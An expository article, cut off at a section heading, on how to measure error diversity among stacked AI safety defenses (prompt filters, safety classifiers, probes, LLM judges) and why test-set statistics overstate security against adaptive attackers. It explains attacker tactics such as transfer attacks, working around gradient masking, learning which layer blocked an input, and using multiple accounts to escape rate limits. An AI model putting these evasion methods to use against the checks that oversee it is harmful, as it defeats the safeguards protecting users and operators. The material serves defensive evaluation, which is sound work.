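# Measured diversity among AI defenses and the adaptive attacker

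## How the diversity of defenses is measured

Developers usually combine several defenses to keep an AI system safe. A chatbot may have a filter on incoming prompts, a second model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations. An agent that can run commands may have each command checked against a list of fixed rules and then by a language model acting as a judge. Each defense is a *member* of a *stack*, which consists of the members, the order they run in, and the rule that combines their verdicts.

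People stack defenses because they expect one to catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trace this expectation to ensemble learning, the branch of machine learning that combines several classifiers into one. Combining classifiers helps to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that people have mostly inferred that language model safeguards fail differently from how dissimilar their mechanisms look. A keyword rule and a neural network look dissimilar, for example, but one still has to check whether they fail on different inputs.

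Measuring diversity takes little effort. Evaluators run every defense in the stack on the same fixed set of inputs, note which ones each gets wrong, and compute a statistic of how far the errors overlap. Any such statistic measures *test-set diversity*. It describes inputs that nobody has optimized against the stack, and an attacker has no reason to stick to those. How much the statistic reveals about security against someone searching for one input that beats every defense at once depends first on exactly what it counts.

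### Two ways to combine verdicts

The most common rule in security is that any member of a stack can block an input. A harmful input then gets through only if every member misses it, which is a *joint miss*, but a single member's false alarm is enough to stop a harmless request. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) treats the two kinds of error separately for this reason.

The other usual rule is majority vote, which most research on ensembles assumes. If three members each miss 10% of harmful inputs and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, a stack that lets any member block misses 0.1% of harmful inputs and blocks about 3% of harmless ones. Under majority vote, it misses 2.8% and wrongly blocks about 0.03%. A deployer with much to fear from a single miss will tend to let any member block, while one with many ordinary users has some reason to use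 majority vote, since it blocks fewer harmless inputs.

All four figures come from multiplying error rates, which Yang calls the multiplication argument for stacking. Multiplying is valid only if the errors are independent. If all three members miss the same 10% of harmful inputs, the stack also misses 10% under either rule, and two of the members add cost without catching any additional harmful inputs.

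### Attackers and what they know

An *adversarial example* is an input built to make a model err. In the classic case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Language models have their own versions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to do what its designer meant it to refuse, from *prompt injections*, in which an outsider tries to turn the system against its own user, for example to leak private data or delete files.

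A *static attack*, such as running a published list of old jailbreak prompts against a new filter, does not take the defenses into account. An *adaptive attacker* knows or learns how the defenses work and optimizes against them by repeatedly trying an input, seeing how close it came, and changing it. The optimizer may be a gradient method, a search algorithm, a second language model or a human. Against a stack of defenses, the adaptive attacker wants *joint evasion*, an input that gets past the whole stack and still does what the attacker wanted. A prompt so disguised that the model no longer understands it fails the second condition, even if it gets past every filter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

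Attackers also differ in what they can see. With *white-box* access, they have the model's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. With *black-box* access, they see at most the outputs, either as numerical scores or only as the final answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a range of gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the design. Anything a defender keeps secret should be easy to replace, like a cryptographic key, and impossible to extract by querying the system.

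Attackers can often work around limited access to a target because attacks *transfer* between models. An attacker can train a substitute model, build a white-box attack on it, and use the same input unchanged on the real target. Transfer can also weaken a stack of defenses, because a single search can defeat several members if an input built against one tends to work on the next.

*Gradient masking* makes weak defenses look strong. Many attacks follow the gradient towards an error, and some defenses distort the gradient so that the search stalls, even though the inputs that would succeed still exist. As Carlini and colleagues explain, an attacker who understands the defense can recover useful gradients by querying the model from outside, or can optimize a different objective. A failed attack may therefore mean that no successful input exists, or only that the optimizer got stuck.

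### Four statistics from one table

The diversity of a pair of members is measured from a two-by-two table. Both members receive the same N harmful inputs, all of which should be blocked, and each input goes into one of four cells according to whether each member blocks it.

| | Member 2 right | Member 2 misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Member 1 right** | a | b |
| **Member 1 misses** | c | d |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, collected ten diversity statistics that start from records of this kind. Four of them compare members pair by pair:

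- Q-statistic: Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)
- Phi: φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))
- Disagreement: (b + c) / N
- Double fault: d / N

The Q-statistic, which the statistician Udny Yule introduced in 1900, runs from −1 to 1. Its expected value is 0 when the members err independently. It is positive when they tend to fail together and negative when they tend to fail on different inputs. Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two right-or-wrong records. It has the same numerator as Q, so the two always have the same sign. Phi's denominator is the square root of the product of (a + b)(c + d) and (a + c)(b + d). Both of these contain Q's denominator, ad + bc, plus other terms that are never negative, so phi is never larger in size than Q. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which exactly one member errs, and double fault is the share on which both do. For a stack of more than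 two members, researchers usually average the statistic over all pairs.

Suppose two detectors each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful inputs. From the miss rates alone, we can't tell how many inputs both detectors miss, which could be any number from 0 to 100.

| Joint misses | a | b | c | d | Q | Phi | Disagreement | Double fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −1 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0 |
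| 10 | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 840 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

If two defenses each miss 10% of 1,000 inputs and their misses are independent, we would expect both to miss the same 10 inputs, which gives a Q and a phi of 0. With 40 joint misses, Q is 0.81 but phi is only 0.33. Because the two measures can differ this much on the same data, a correlation of 0.3 in one evaluation and a Q of 0.8 in another do not show that the second pair of defenses is worse.

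Q is also unstable when shared misses are rare. If both members miss some inputs but never the same one, cell d is empty and Q equals −1, however few the misses. Two good detectors that each miss 10 of 1,000 inputs, independently, would share a miss in only about one test set in ten. The other test sets would give Q = −1, the best possible score, but one shared miss would make Q strongly positive. If a member never errs, Q and phi are undefined because both formulas divide zero by zero. The more accurate the members are, the more harmful inputs are needed for these statistics to be informative.

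### From correlation to joint misses

A deployer whose stack blocks on any alarm cares about the joint miss rate, and phi gives it exactly. Write p1 and p2 for the two miss rates. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The covariance of the two miss records is the joint miss rate minus p1p2, and a yes-or-no record with rate p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

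joint miss rate = p1p2 + φ × √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2)).

With 40 joint misses, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.33 × 0.09 = 0.04, which matches the count. The term p1p2 is the joint miss rate under the multiplication argument, and the rest corrects for correlated errors. When each defense has a miss rate of 10%, a phi of 0.33, which many people would call a modest correlation, makes the joint miss rate four times the rate given by multiplication alone.

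The second detector still helps despite the correlation. The first detector alone lets 100 harmful inputs through, and the two together let through 40. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that a second member reduces misses whenever it blocks anything the first one admits. Correlation shrinks the benefit but removes it only when the second member misses everything the first one misses.

Phi has a quirk when the miss rates differ. Two members can have identical records only if they miss equally often, so phi can reach 1 only then. For p1 no larger than p2, Yang gives the ceiling as

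φmax = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1))).

If a detector misses 10% of attacks and a crude blocklist misses 50%, phi can be at most 0.33. At that value, the blocklist misses everything the detector misses and adds nothing to the stack. For the two equal detectors above, the same phi still left a good deal of benefit from combining them. Q would differ between the two cases, at 1 for the blocklist pair and 0.81 for the equal pair. It helps to report phi with its maximum, or simply to report the four counts.

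The identity also holds only if both members judge the same input in parallel. Real stacks often run their members in sequence, and a member that rewrites the prompt changes what the next one receives. Even when the condition is met, the identity covers only whether two members fail on the same input, one of three quantities that Alotaibi and Ahmed separate when evaluating a stack.

### Which errors the test set contains

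So far every input has been harmful, but many test sets consist of benign inputs because ordinary traffic is plentiful and labeled attacks are scarce. The same formulas work on benign inputs, but an error there is a false alarm. Cell d then counts harmless requests that both members block, and Q describes how their false alarms overlap. This Q doesn't measure misses, so two detectors can have a Q of 0 on benign inputs and still miss exactly the same attacks.

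*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) proposes a defense against prompt injection in which several detectors vote and the system raises an alarm when the votes exceed a quorum. If each detector's false-alarm rate is at most β and the false alarms are approximately independent, the chance that L detectors with quorum Γ wrongly raise the alarm is at most exp(−2L(Γ/L − β)²). With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a quorum of half the detectors, the bound is about 0.8% for ten detectors and under 0.01% for twenty. This is a good reason to expect few needless refusals, but it is easy to misread as evidence that few injections will succeed. The derivation concerns only benign inputs, so the bound would hold even if all twenty detectors missed the same attacks.

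Pooling harmful and benign inputs can make two detectors' errors look dependent even when they are nearly independent within each group. The 1,000 harmful inputs have 10 joint misses and a Q of 0. Suppose that on another 9,000 inputs, all benign, each detector raises 90 false alarms, one of them shared. Q for the benign inputs is 0.05, about what independence predicts. Q for all 10,000 inputs is 0.54, because both detectors err more often on harmful inputs than on benign ones. A diversity figure should therefore state which inputs it covers.

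### How well diversity predicts accuracy

The double fault of two members is the rate at which both miss the same attack, so if a pair blocks whenever either member raises an alarm, its double fault equals its miss rate on the inputs tested. For larger teams and for votes, the link between a diversity statistic and the team's performance has to be tested by experiment. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested how closely their ten statistics tracked the gain from a majority vote, meaning the vote's accuracy minus that of the best single member.

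They began with simulated teams of three, five or nine classifiers, all about equally accurate, in which every pair had roughly the same Q. All ten diversity statistics closely tracked the gain, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value. They warned that the correlations were this strong partly because they had designed the teams to cover the available range of Q evenly and made all pairs within a team alike.

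Next they dropped the requirement that the pairs be alike. They enumerated all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each get 18 of 30 items right (an accuracy of 0.6), and the rank correlation between average Q and the majority vote's accuracy weakened to −0.51. One of these trios has an average Q of −0.158, so its members' errors are negatively related on average, which is supposed to be the ideal. Yet its majority vote gets only 17 of 30 items right (0.567), one fewer than each member gets alone.

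Classifiers 1 and 2 have a Q of 0.75 and are both wrong on the same 8 items. Classifier 3 is right on all 8, but the other two outvote it each time. The average Q doesn't show this because Classifier 3's pairings with the other two have Q values of −0.72 and −0.50, which pull the average below zero.

No item in this example defeats all three classifiers, so if the 30 items were attacks and any classifier could block, the three together would stop every attack. The same value of Q can therefore describe a vote that is worse than its members and a blocking stack that is perfect on the test set. Averages over pairs also do not determine how many attacks a blocking stack lets through. Suppose a stack has three members and each pair shares 10 misses. The stack lets through 10 attacks if all three members miss the same 10, but none if each pair shares a different 10, and the average double fault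 is the same in both cases.

Kuncheva and Whitaker then tested real classifiers on medical records of 569 breast tumors. They divided ten measurements among three classifiers in every possible way that gave them 4, 4 and 2 or 4, 3 and 3 measurements, and did this with two types of classifier, which made 14,700 teams. The gain from majority vote had a correlation of −0.17 with Q, −0.21 with phi and 0.33 with disagreement. Its correlation with double fault was 0.18, which has the wrong sign, since a high double fault means low diversity. They concluded that the measures had "no useful predictive value" here, though they also noted that the gains were small and perhaps too small to detect with any such statistic. They thought that aiming for diverse classifiers is sensible, but that measuring the diversity usefully was an unsolved problem. They still recommended Q, mainly because it is easy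 to calculate and interpret.

Shipp and Kuncheva (2002), in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, compared ten diversity measures with ten ways of combining classifiers on two data sets. Only double fault and a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs showed a reasonable correlation with majority vote. This did not surprise them, because both measures are indirectly tied to the team's accuracy.

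The link between measured diversity and ensemble accuracy is still fairly weak for language models. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three question-answering benchmarks. The majority vote beat the best member in 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of trios, respectively. In every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. But the two weaker models outvoted the best member when it was right roughly three to four times as often as they corrected it when it was wrong.

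Kim also shows why a high disagreement score can mislead. A pair's average error rate equals its double fault plus half its disagreement (in the example above, 0.01 + 0.09 or 0.04 + 0.06, both 0.10). Adding weak models therefore tends to raise disagreement without adding any useful difference. In the raw data, trios that disagreed more gained less from voting, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.69. When Kim held the best and the average accuracy fixed, the correlation became mildly positive on two benchmarks and stayed slightly negative on the third. Anyone comparing the diversity of two stacks should first check that their members are about equally good.

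Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured diversity without using errors. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs that scored as more different chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, with an average partial correlation of −0.216 after controls for meaning and ability. Under majority vote, five-model teams selected on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than teams of similar ability. The effect is modest, but it held on questions that were not used to compute the measure. Those questions were ordinary benchmark items, and no attacker chose them.

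So measured diversity was only weakly related to results even without an attacker. Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, offer what seems to be the best explanation. They examined six of the statistics, including disagreement and double fault, and showed that once average accuracy is fixed, all six depend on a single quantity, the sum over all inputs of the squared number of members that err. A team's safety margin on its worst input depends instead on the largest number of members that err on any one input, and a small sum does not guarantee that this number is small. When they used the measures to pick teams from 300 trained classifiers on 11 data sets, the teams outperformed a single classifier on only two of the data sets.

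In a small example, two teams of five defenses each face 100 attacks, and the members of each team miss 20% on average. In Team A, exactly one member misses each of 95 attacks, nobody misses another 4, and all five miss the last one. In Team B, two members miss each of 50 attacks and nobody misses the other 50. Team A has a disagreement of 0.38 and a double fault of 0.01, against 0.30 and 0.05 for Team B. Team A is therefore more diverse by both measures, but it is also the only team with an attack that all five members miss.

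## What a test-set statistic says about the worst input

An attacker who faces Team A needs only the one attack that all five members miss. It makes no difference that this attack was just 1% of the test set, provided the attacker can find it. Even so, people often argue from test-set averages to security, in three steps:

1. The members err independently on the test set.
2. The stack's miss rate is therefore the product of the members' miss rates.
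3. An attacker therefore rarely gets through.

Step 2 follows from step 1 by the definition of independence. Step 3 also needs the premise, usually unstated, that the attacker's inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, in roughly the same proportions. This premise may be about right for someone who pastes old jailbreaks from a public list, if the evaluators used similar lists. It is wrong for an adaptive attacker, whose inputs come from a search.

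Patil (2026) uses the argument in *CivicShield* to support a proposed seven-layer defense for government chatbots. The example is a "crescendo" attack, in which a user starts with harmless questions and escalates over many turns. Patil estimates from the literature the chance that such an attack gets past a filter that classifies intent (30%), a component that tracks risk over the conversation (15%), an anomaly detector (20%), and human reviewers (5%). The product is 0.045%.

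Patil does not rest on that figure, because three of the four layers depend on the meaning of the text and an attack that imitates ordinary conversation might get past all three. The corrected estimate is

P = (product of the bypass rates)^(1 − ρ) × (highest single bypass rate)^ρ,

where ρ runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for fully correlated ones. With ρ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. (Patil's table lists 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2%, which do not follow from the formula.) Patil calls ρ itself an estimate and wants researchers to measure it.

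This correction fixes only step 1. Even at ρ = 1, the formula gives 30%, the estimated bypass rate of the weakest layer, and that estimate assumes a certain kind of attacker. Patil also cites evidence that adaptive attackers get past single-layer defenses more than 90% of the time. Four layers with a 90% bypass rate each would let 66% of attacks through even if they were independent. The 5% for human reviewers is also doubtful, because it applies to conversations that other layers have flagged, and an attack that raises no flags may never reach a reviewer. Without the reviewers, the product is 0.9%, twenty times as high.

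Miss rates can also change a lot when no attacker is optimizing inputs. In Patil's simulation, four of the layers together caught 70.0% of the JailbreakBench-style scenarios Patil wrote, but only 47.0% of the requests in JailbreakBench itself, a public benchmark of harmful requests.

### Programs that fail together

Reliability engineers found a problem with step 1 decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few fairly reliable programs make a very reliable system.

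In the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

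Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities shared failures, so the teaching at one university doesn't explain them. One part of the task was to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

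Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small problem, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that voting systems made of three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some of those trios were still considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

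Why would people who never spoke to each other make the same mistakes? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered a simple model. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs fail on input x. This is the input's difficulty. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

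average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the two programs' average failure probabilities gives the squared average. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically all inputs are equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than independence predicts, however well the managers kept the teams apart. One program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program failed too.

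Littlewood and colleagues give an example with only five possible inputs:

| Input | Share of use | Difficulty θ | Chance that two random programs both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| x3 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| x4 | 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| x5 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.09 |

A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together on 0.0034% of uses. They actually fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. Adding the second program still prevents more than a third of the failures.

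Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In that case, the probability that both programs fail is, at least in theory, lower than the product of their separate failure probabilities.

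In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the same mathematics to a model that writes code and a second model that checks it for flaws. If the two share training data or a base model, the second may tend to overlook the flaws that the first tends to write. Ghanem proposes to measure this by dividing the second model's miss rate on the first model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 means independence. According to Ghanem, two 2026 preprints repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failure.

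### When an opponent chooses the inputs

All of these results are about inputs that arrive by chance. Eckhardt and Lee assume that each input is drawn independently from a fixed *usage distribution*. They also point out that a component is "totally unreliable" if it fails on every input it happens to receive. This possibility rarely matters for most software, but an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that cause failure.

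In the example, suppose an opponent can choose the input and always sends x4. Two randomly chosen programs then fail together 49% of the time, up from 0.37%. The increase comes entirely from the change in usage, because the programs are as diverse as before.

The example has four possible programs. One fails on x2 and x4, two fail on x3 and x4, and the last fails only on x5. If a particular pair comes from the first three, an opponent can defeat both every time by sending x4. If the pair includes the last program, no input defeats both, so the opponent can't win. An opponent can therefore win only if both programs fail on the same input and the opponent can find and use that input.

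A joint miss rate measures something else. Let m1(x) be 1 if Member 1 misses input x and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise m2(x) for Member 2. If P(x) is the share of x among the inputs, then

joint miss rate = sum over all x of P(x) × m1(x) × m2(x).

An attacker can raise the joint miss rate by changing only the input distribution P, without changing either member. If both members miss x and the attacker sends only x, the joint miss rate becomes 1. Q, phi, disagreement and double fault all depend on P in the same way, so none of them can rule this out.

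Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the earlier reliability models to computer security. Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, where an attack succeeds if both miss it. The probability that both miss is still the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance, but the average is now over attacks, and they note that the attack population "is under the control of attackers". They therefore want evaluators to report miss rates for each type of attack, and they complain that most published tests give only an overall average.

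Two detectors can have a low average joint miss rate and still be weak against one type of attack. In a made-up example, Detector A misses 1% of credential attacks and 50% of network attacks, while Detector B misses 50% and 1%. Each misses 30% of a third type, and their errors are independent within each type. If the test set is 45% credential attacks, 45% network attacks and 10% of the third type, each detector misses 26% overall. If their errors were also independent across the whole test set, both would miss 6.7% of attacks. They actually both miss only 1.35%, because they are good at catching different types. This is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller hoped for. But an attacker who notices the pattern and sends only the third type gets through 9% of the time, which is worse for the defender than the 6.7% expected from independent detectors.

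Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities still have a place in security. The attacker acts deliberately, but the defender doesn't know what the attacker will do, and probability is the right way to express that uncertainty. This seems correct, but it doesn't make step 3 valid. The probabilities have to describe the attacks that people will send against this particular stack, and a test set made before the stack existed may not represent those attacks well. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the probabilities can be hard to estimate. They suggest that vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data to extrapolate from, while a one-off attack by a hostile government leaves almost none.

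They also describe a more promising kind, "tailored" diversity, in which the designer chooses each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. This is meant to shrink the overlap directly, whereas merely making the layers different may or may not shrink it.

### Independent members must share some misses

Suppose that steps 1 and 2 hold perfectly, as they do for the earlier pair of detectors, which each miss 10% of harmful inputs and have a Q of 0. Some harmful inputs still get past both detectors, although their joint miss rate of 1% is usually presented as good news. Any two independent detectors with non-zero miss rates must share some misses, because their joint miss rate is the product of two positive numbers.

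The least sophisticated attacker just keeps trying fresh harmful inputs at random. After n tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^n, which reaches 95% after about 300 tries. Against one member alone, it would take 29. The second member makes the attack about ten times as long, which for a script may mean a few more minutes. (This assumes that any harmful input will do. An attacker with one particular request in mind needs many ways of phrasing it, and some requests may be harder to get through than others.)

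Suppose the evaluators run 1,000 harmful inputs and find no joint misses, meaning at least one member blocks each input. If the true joint miss rate were 0.3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. So they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If the rate is 0.3%, an attacker with 1,000 random tries has about a 95% chance of getting through.

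Establishing a lower failure rate takes many more tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. The calculation applies only if the tests resemble real use. For life-critical software, where the acceptable failure rate is far lower, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. A larger test set narrows the estimate only for inputs like those in the set, so it can't show that an attacker won't find a different kind of input that causes a failure.

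### Evading two unrelated detectors

Multiplication predicts how long random retrying takes, but random retrying is a weak attack. Optimization works differently, as a simple geometric case shows.

Suppose one detector blocks an input if its feature u is above 0, and another blocks it if its feature v is above 0. The features are perpendicular, so an attacker can change either one without changing the other. Among harmful inputs, u and v are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.78. Each detector then misses 10% of harmful inputs, 1% get past both, and Q is 0.

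An attacker starts with an average harmful input, at u = 1 and v = 1, which both detectors block. Evading either detector alone takes a shift of 1, and the two shifts are perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, evading both takes a diagonal shift of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

The second detector forces the attacker to shift an input 41% farther, but it does not square the attacker's probability of success. An attacker who can shift an input by 1.5 still evades both detectors, and one limited to 0.9 could not evade even one. The combination helps only against an attacker whose limit is between 1 and 1.41, who could evade either detector alone but not both together. With n detectors that use perpendicular features, the required distance grows only as √n. Ten detectors raise it to 3.16, although multiplying their individual miss rates would give a joint miss rate of one in ten billion.

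The result depends on how we measure the size of the attacker's change to the input. Research on image classifiers often limits the largest change to any single pixel instead of the total distance. If the two detectors read separate pixels, an attacker under that limit can change both sets at once, so adding the second detector doesn't increase the size of the change needed by this measure.

Diversity can also help by much more than 41%. If α is the angle between the directions in which the attacker must move to evade the two detectors, the distance for evading both is 1/cos(α/2). This is 1 if the directions are the same, 1.41 at 90 degrees and 2 at 120 degrees. It grows without limit as the directions become opposite, because a change that helps evade one detector then makes the other harder to evade. The angle describes how the detectors respond to an attacker's changes, while Q describes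 how their errors coincide on unmodified inputs, so evaluators can't assume that one reveals the other.

Real detectors are rarely this simple. Their boundaries curve, the attacker may not know which way to move an input, and an input that has been changed enough may no longer do any harm. These complications can make evasion harder or easier, but none of them justifies multiplying the detectors' miss rates.

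### What diversity costs the attacker

A defender can reply that security is always a matter of cost. No stack stops every attack, and a second member that makes the search ten times as long has done its job. This is a good reply when the attacker can't afford the longer search. With the two independent members from before, the chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Random attempts allowed | One member | Two members |
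|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | 63% |
| 300 | over 99% | 95% |

If the system bans a user after three blocked attempts, the second member makes a large difference. By 300 attempts, it makes almost none.

Detection has a similar effect. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. An attacker facing one member succeeds before that happens about 69% of the time, compared with 17% against two. The second member helps by making the attacker fail more often, which gives the defender more chances to notice. Patil proposes several controls that rely on this: limiting how often a user can send messages, restricting or ending a session after a set number of violations, and tightening the whole system when many sessions look like one campaign. Patil also derives a limit on how many turns an attacker can last, but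 notes that attackers who adapt as they go may partly get around it.

These controls are much less effective if the attacker can start over. With ten accounts and 20 attempts on each, the chance of success against two members rises back to 87%. An attacker who has a copy of the stack, or substitutes similar enough for attacks to transfer, can search in private and send only the input that works. The attacker may also need to search only once because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it.

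The number of tries also depends on whether the attacker can work on one member at a time. If a system returns only "blocked", an attacker who succeeds against each of two independent members on 10% of tries needs 100 tries on average to beat both at once. If the system reveals which member blocked the input, and the attacker can change what one member receives without affecting the other, the attacker needs about 10 tries for each, or 20 in all. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example with passwords. Guessing a separate password for each of N servers takes about N times the effort of guessing one, but if all the servers have the same back door, the extra servers add hardly any effort.

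The reply that the worst input is hard to find therefore depends on facts that a diversity statistic doesn't measure, such as how many attempts attackers get, what the system reveals, and whether they can practice elsewhere. It is strongest for hosted systems that allow few attempts, impose real penalties and give little feedback, and weak for a model or filter that anyone can download.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

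If a fixed test set is not enough, evaluators might attack each member with an optimizer and compare the results. This is better than using old jailbreaks, but Alotaibi and Ahmed show that it measures something other than what people tend to have in mind. They distinguish three quantities by what the evaluator holds fixed.

*Behavior-level co-vulnerability* concerns whether the same harmful requests, called behaviors, get past both members. The evaluator attacks each member separately with prompts optimized against that member, so the two may see entirely different prompts.

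To measure *prompt-level co-failure*, the evaluator gives both members exactly the same prompt and checks whether both miss it. This is the quantity in the formula for the joint miss rate.

*Assembled-stack residual* is the attack success rate that remains when the attacker optimizes against the whole stack. Only the stack is fixed, which is the situation a deployer faces.

It is easy to confuse defenses that fail on the same behaviors with defenses that fail on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version of their paper measured behavior-level co-vulnerability but described defenses that "fail on the same inputs".

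A small example shows that none of the three can be worked out from the other two. Two members guard a chatbot, and an evaluator has ten harmful requests. For each request, the evaluator optimizes one prompt against Member 1 and another against Member 2, then shows all 20 prompts to both members. Finally, an attacker searches for prompts that beat the assembled stack. Here are four possible outcomes:

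| Case | Requests that get past both members when attacked separately | Prompts that both members miss | Requests that get past the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| X | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Y | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Z | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

In Case W, telling a fluent story gets every request past Member 1 and using a coded message gets every request past Member 2, but each member blocks the prompts that beat the other, so no prompt beats both. Case X gives the same results when the members are attacked separately, but an attack on the whole stack finds a third phrasing of each request that beats both. The separate searches missed it because each was aimed at only one member. In Case Y, every prompt optimized against one member also works on the other. In Case Z, Member 1 is vulnerable on five of the requests and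 Member 2 on the other five.

Cases W and X differ only in the residual, X and Y only in co-failure, and W and Z only in co-vulnerability. An evaluator who has measured any two of these quantities may still be wrong about the third. The pair W and X is the dangerous one, because a defender who saw only the first two columns could reasonably call the members complementary, yet in Case X would lose on all ten requests.

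Co-vulnerability would set an upper limit on the residual if every search were exhaustive and all members read the same unaltered input, because any prompt that beat the whole stack would also beat each member. In practice, a search against one member can miss a prompt that a search against the stack later finds, and a member that rewrites the prompt changes the input to the next one. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore conclude that separate measurements do not predict the residual in either direction. When they measured all three quantities on a stack of seven safeguards, combining the separate results made the stack look safer than it was.

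## Three combined image defenses attacked in 2017

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defenses against adversarial examples gives an image classifier a strong one. As far as they knew, nobody had investigated this before. They attacked three combinations and beat all of them. The classifiers and defenses are now mainly of historical interest, but the attacks still show how an adaptive attacker handles several members of a combination at once.

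The attacker had white-box access and knew every defense. The images came from two standard data sets, MNIST (small gray pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of ten kinds of object). From each, He and colleagues drew 100 test images at random and dropped those that the classifier already got wrong. They measured *distortion* as the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. Since the attacks nearly always succeeded, the distortion they needed is more informative than their success rate.

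Against a single classifier F, the attack looks for a changed image x′ that minimizes

loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖² + c × J(F(x′), y).

The first term is the squared distortion from the original image x. The second is a penalty J that falls as the classifier moves towards the error the attacker wants, where y is either the correct label to avoid or the wrong label to reach. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distortion. The attacker uses a gradient method to minimize the total. To attack a combination of defenses, the attacker has to rewrite the loss to cover every defense in it.

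### Feature squeezing

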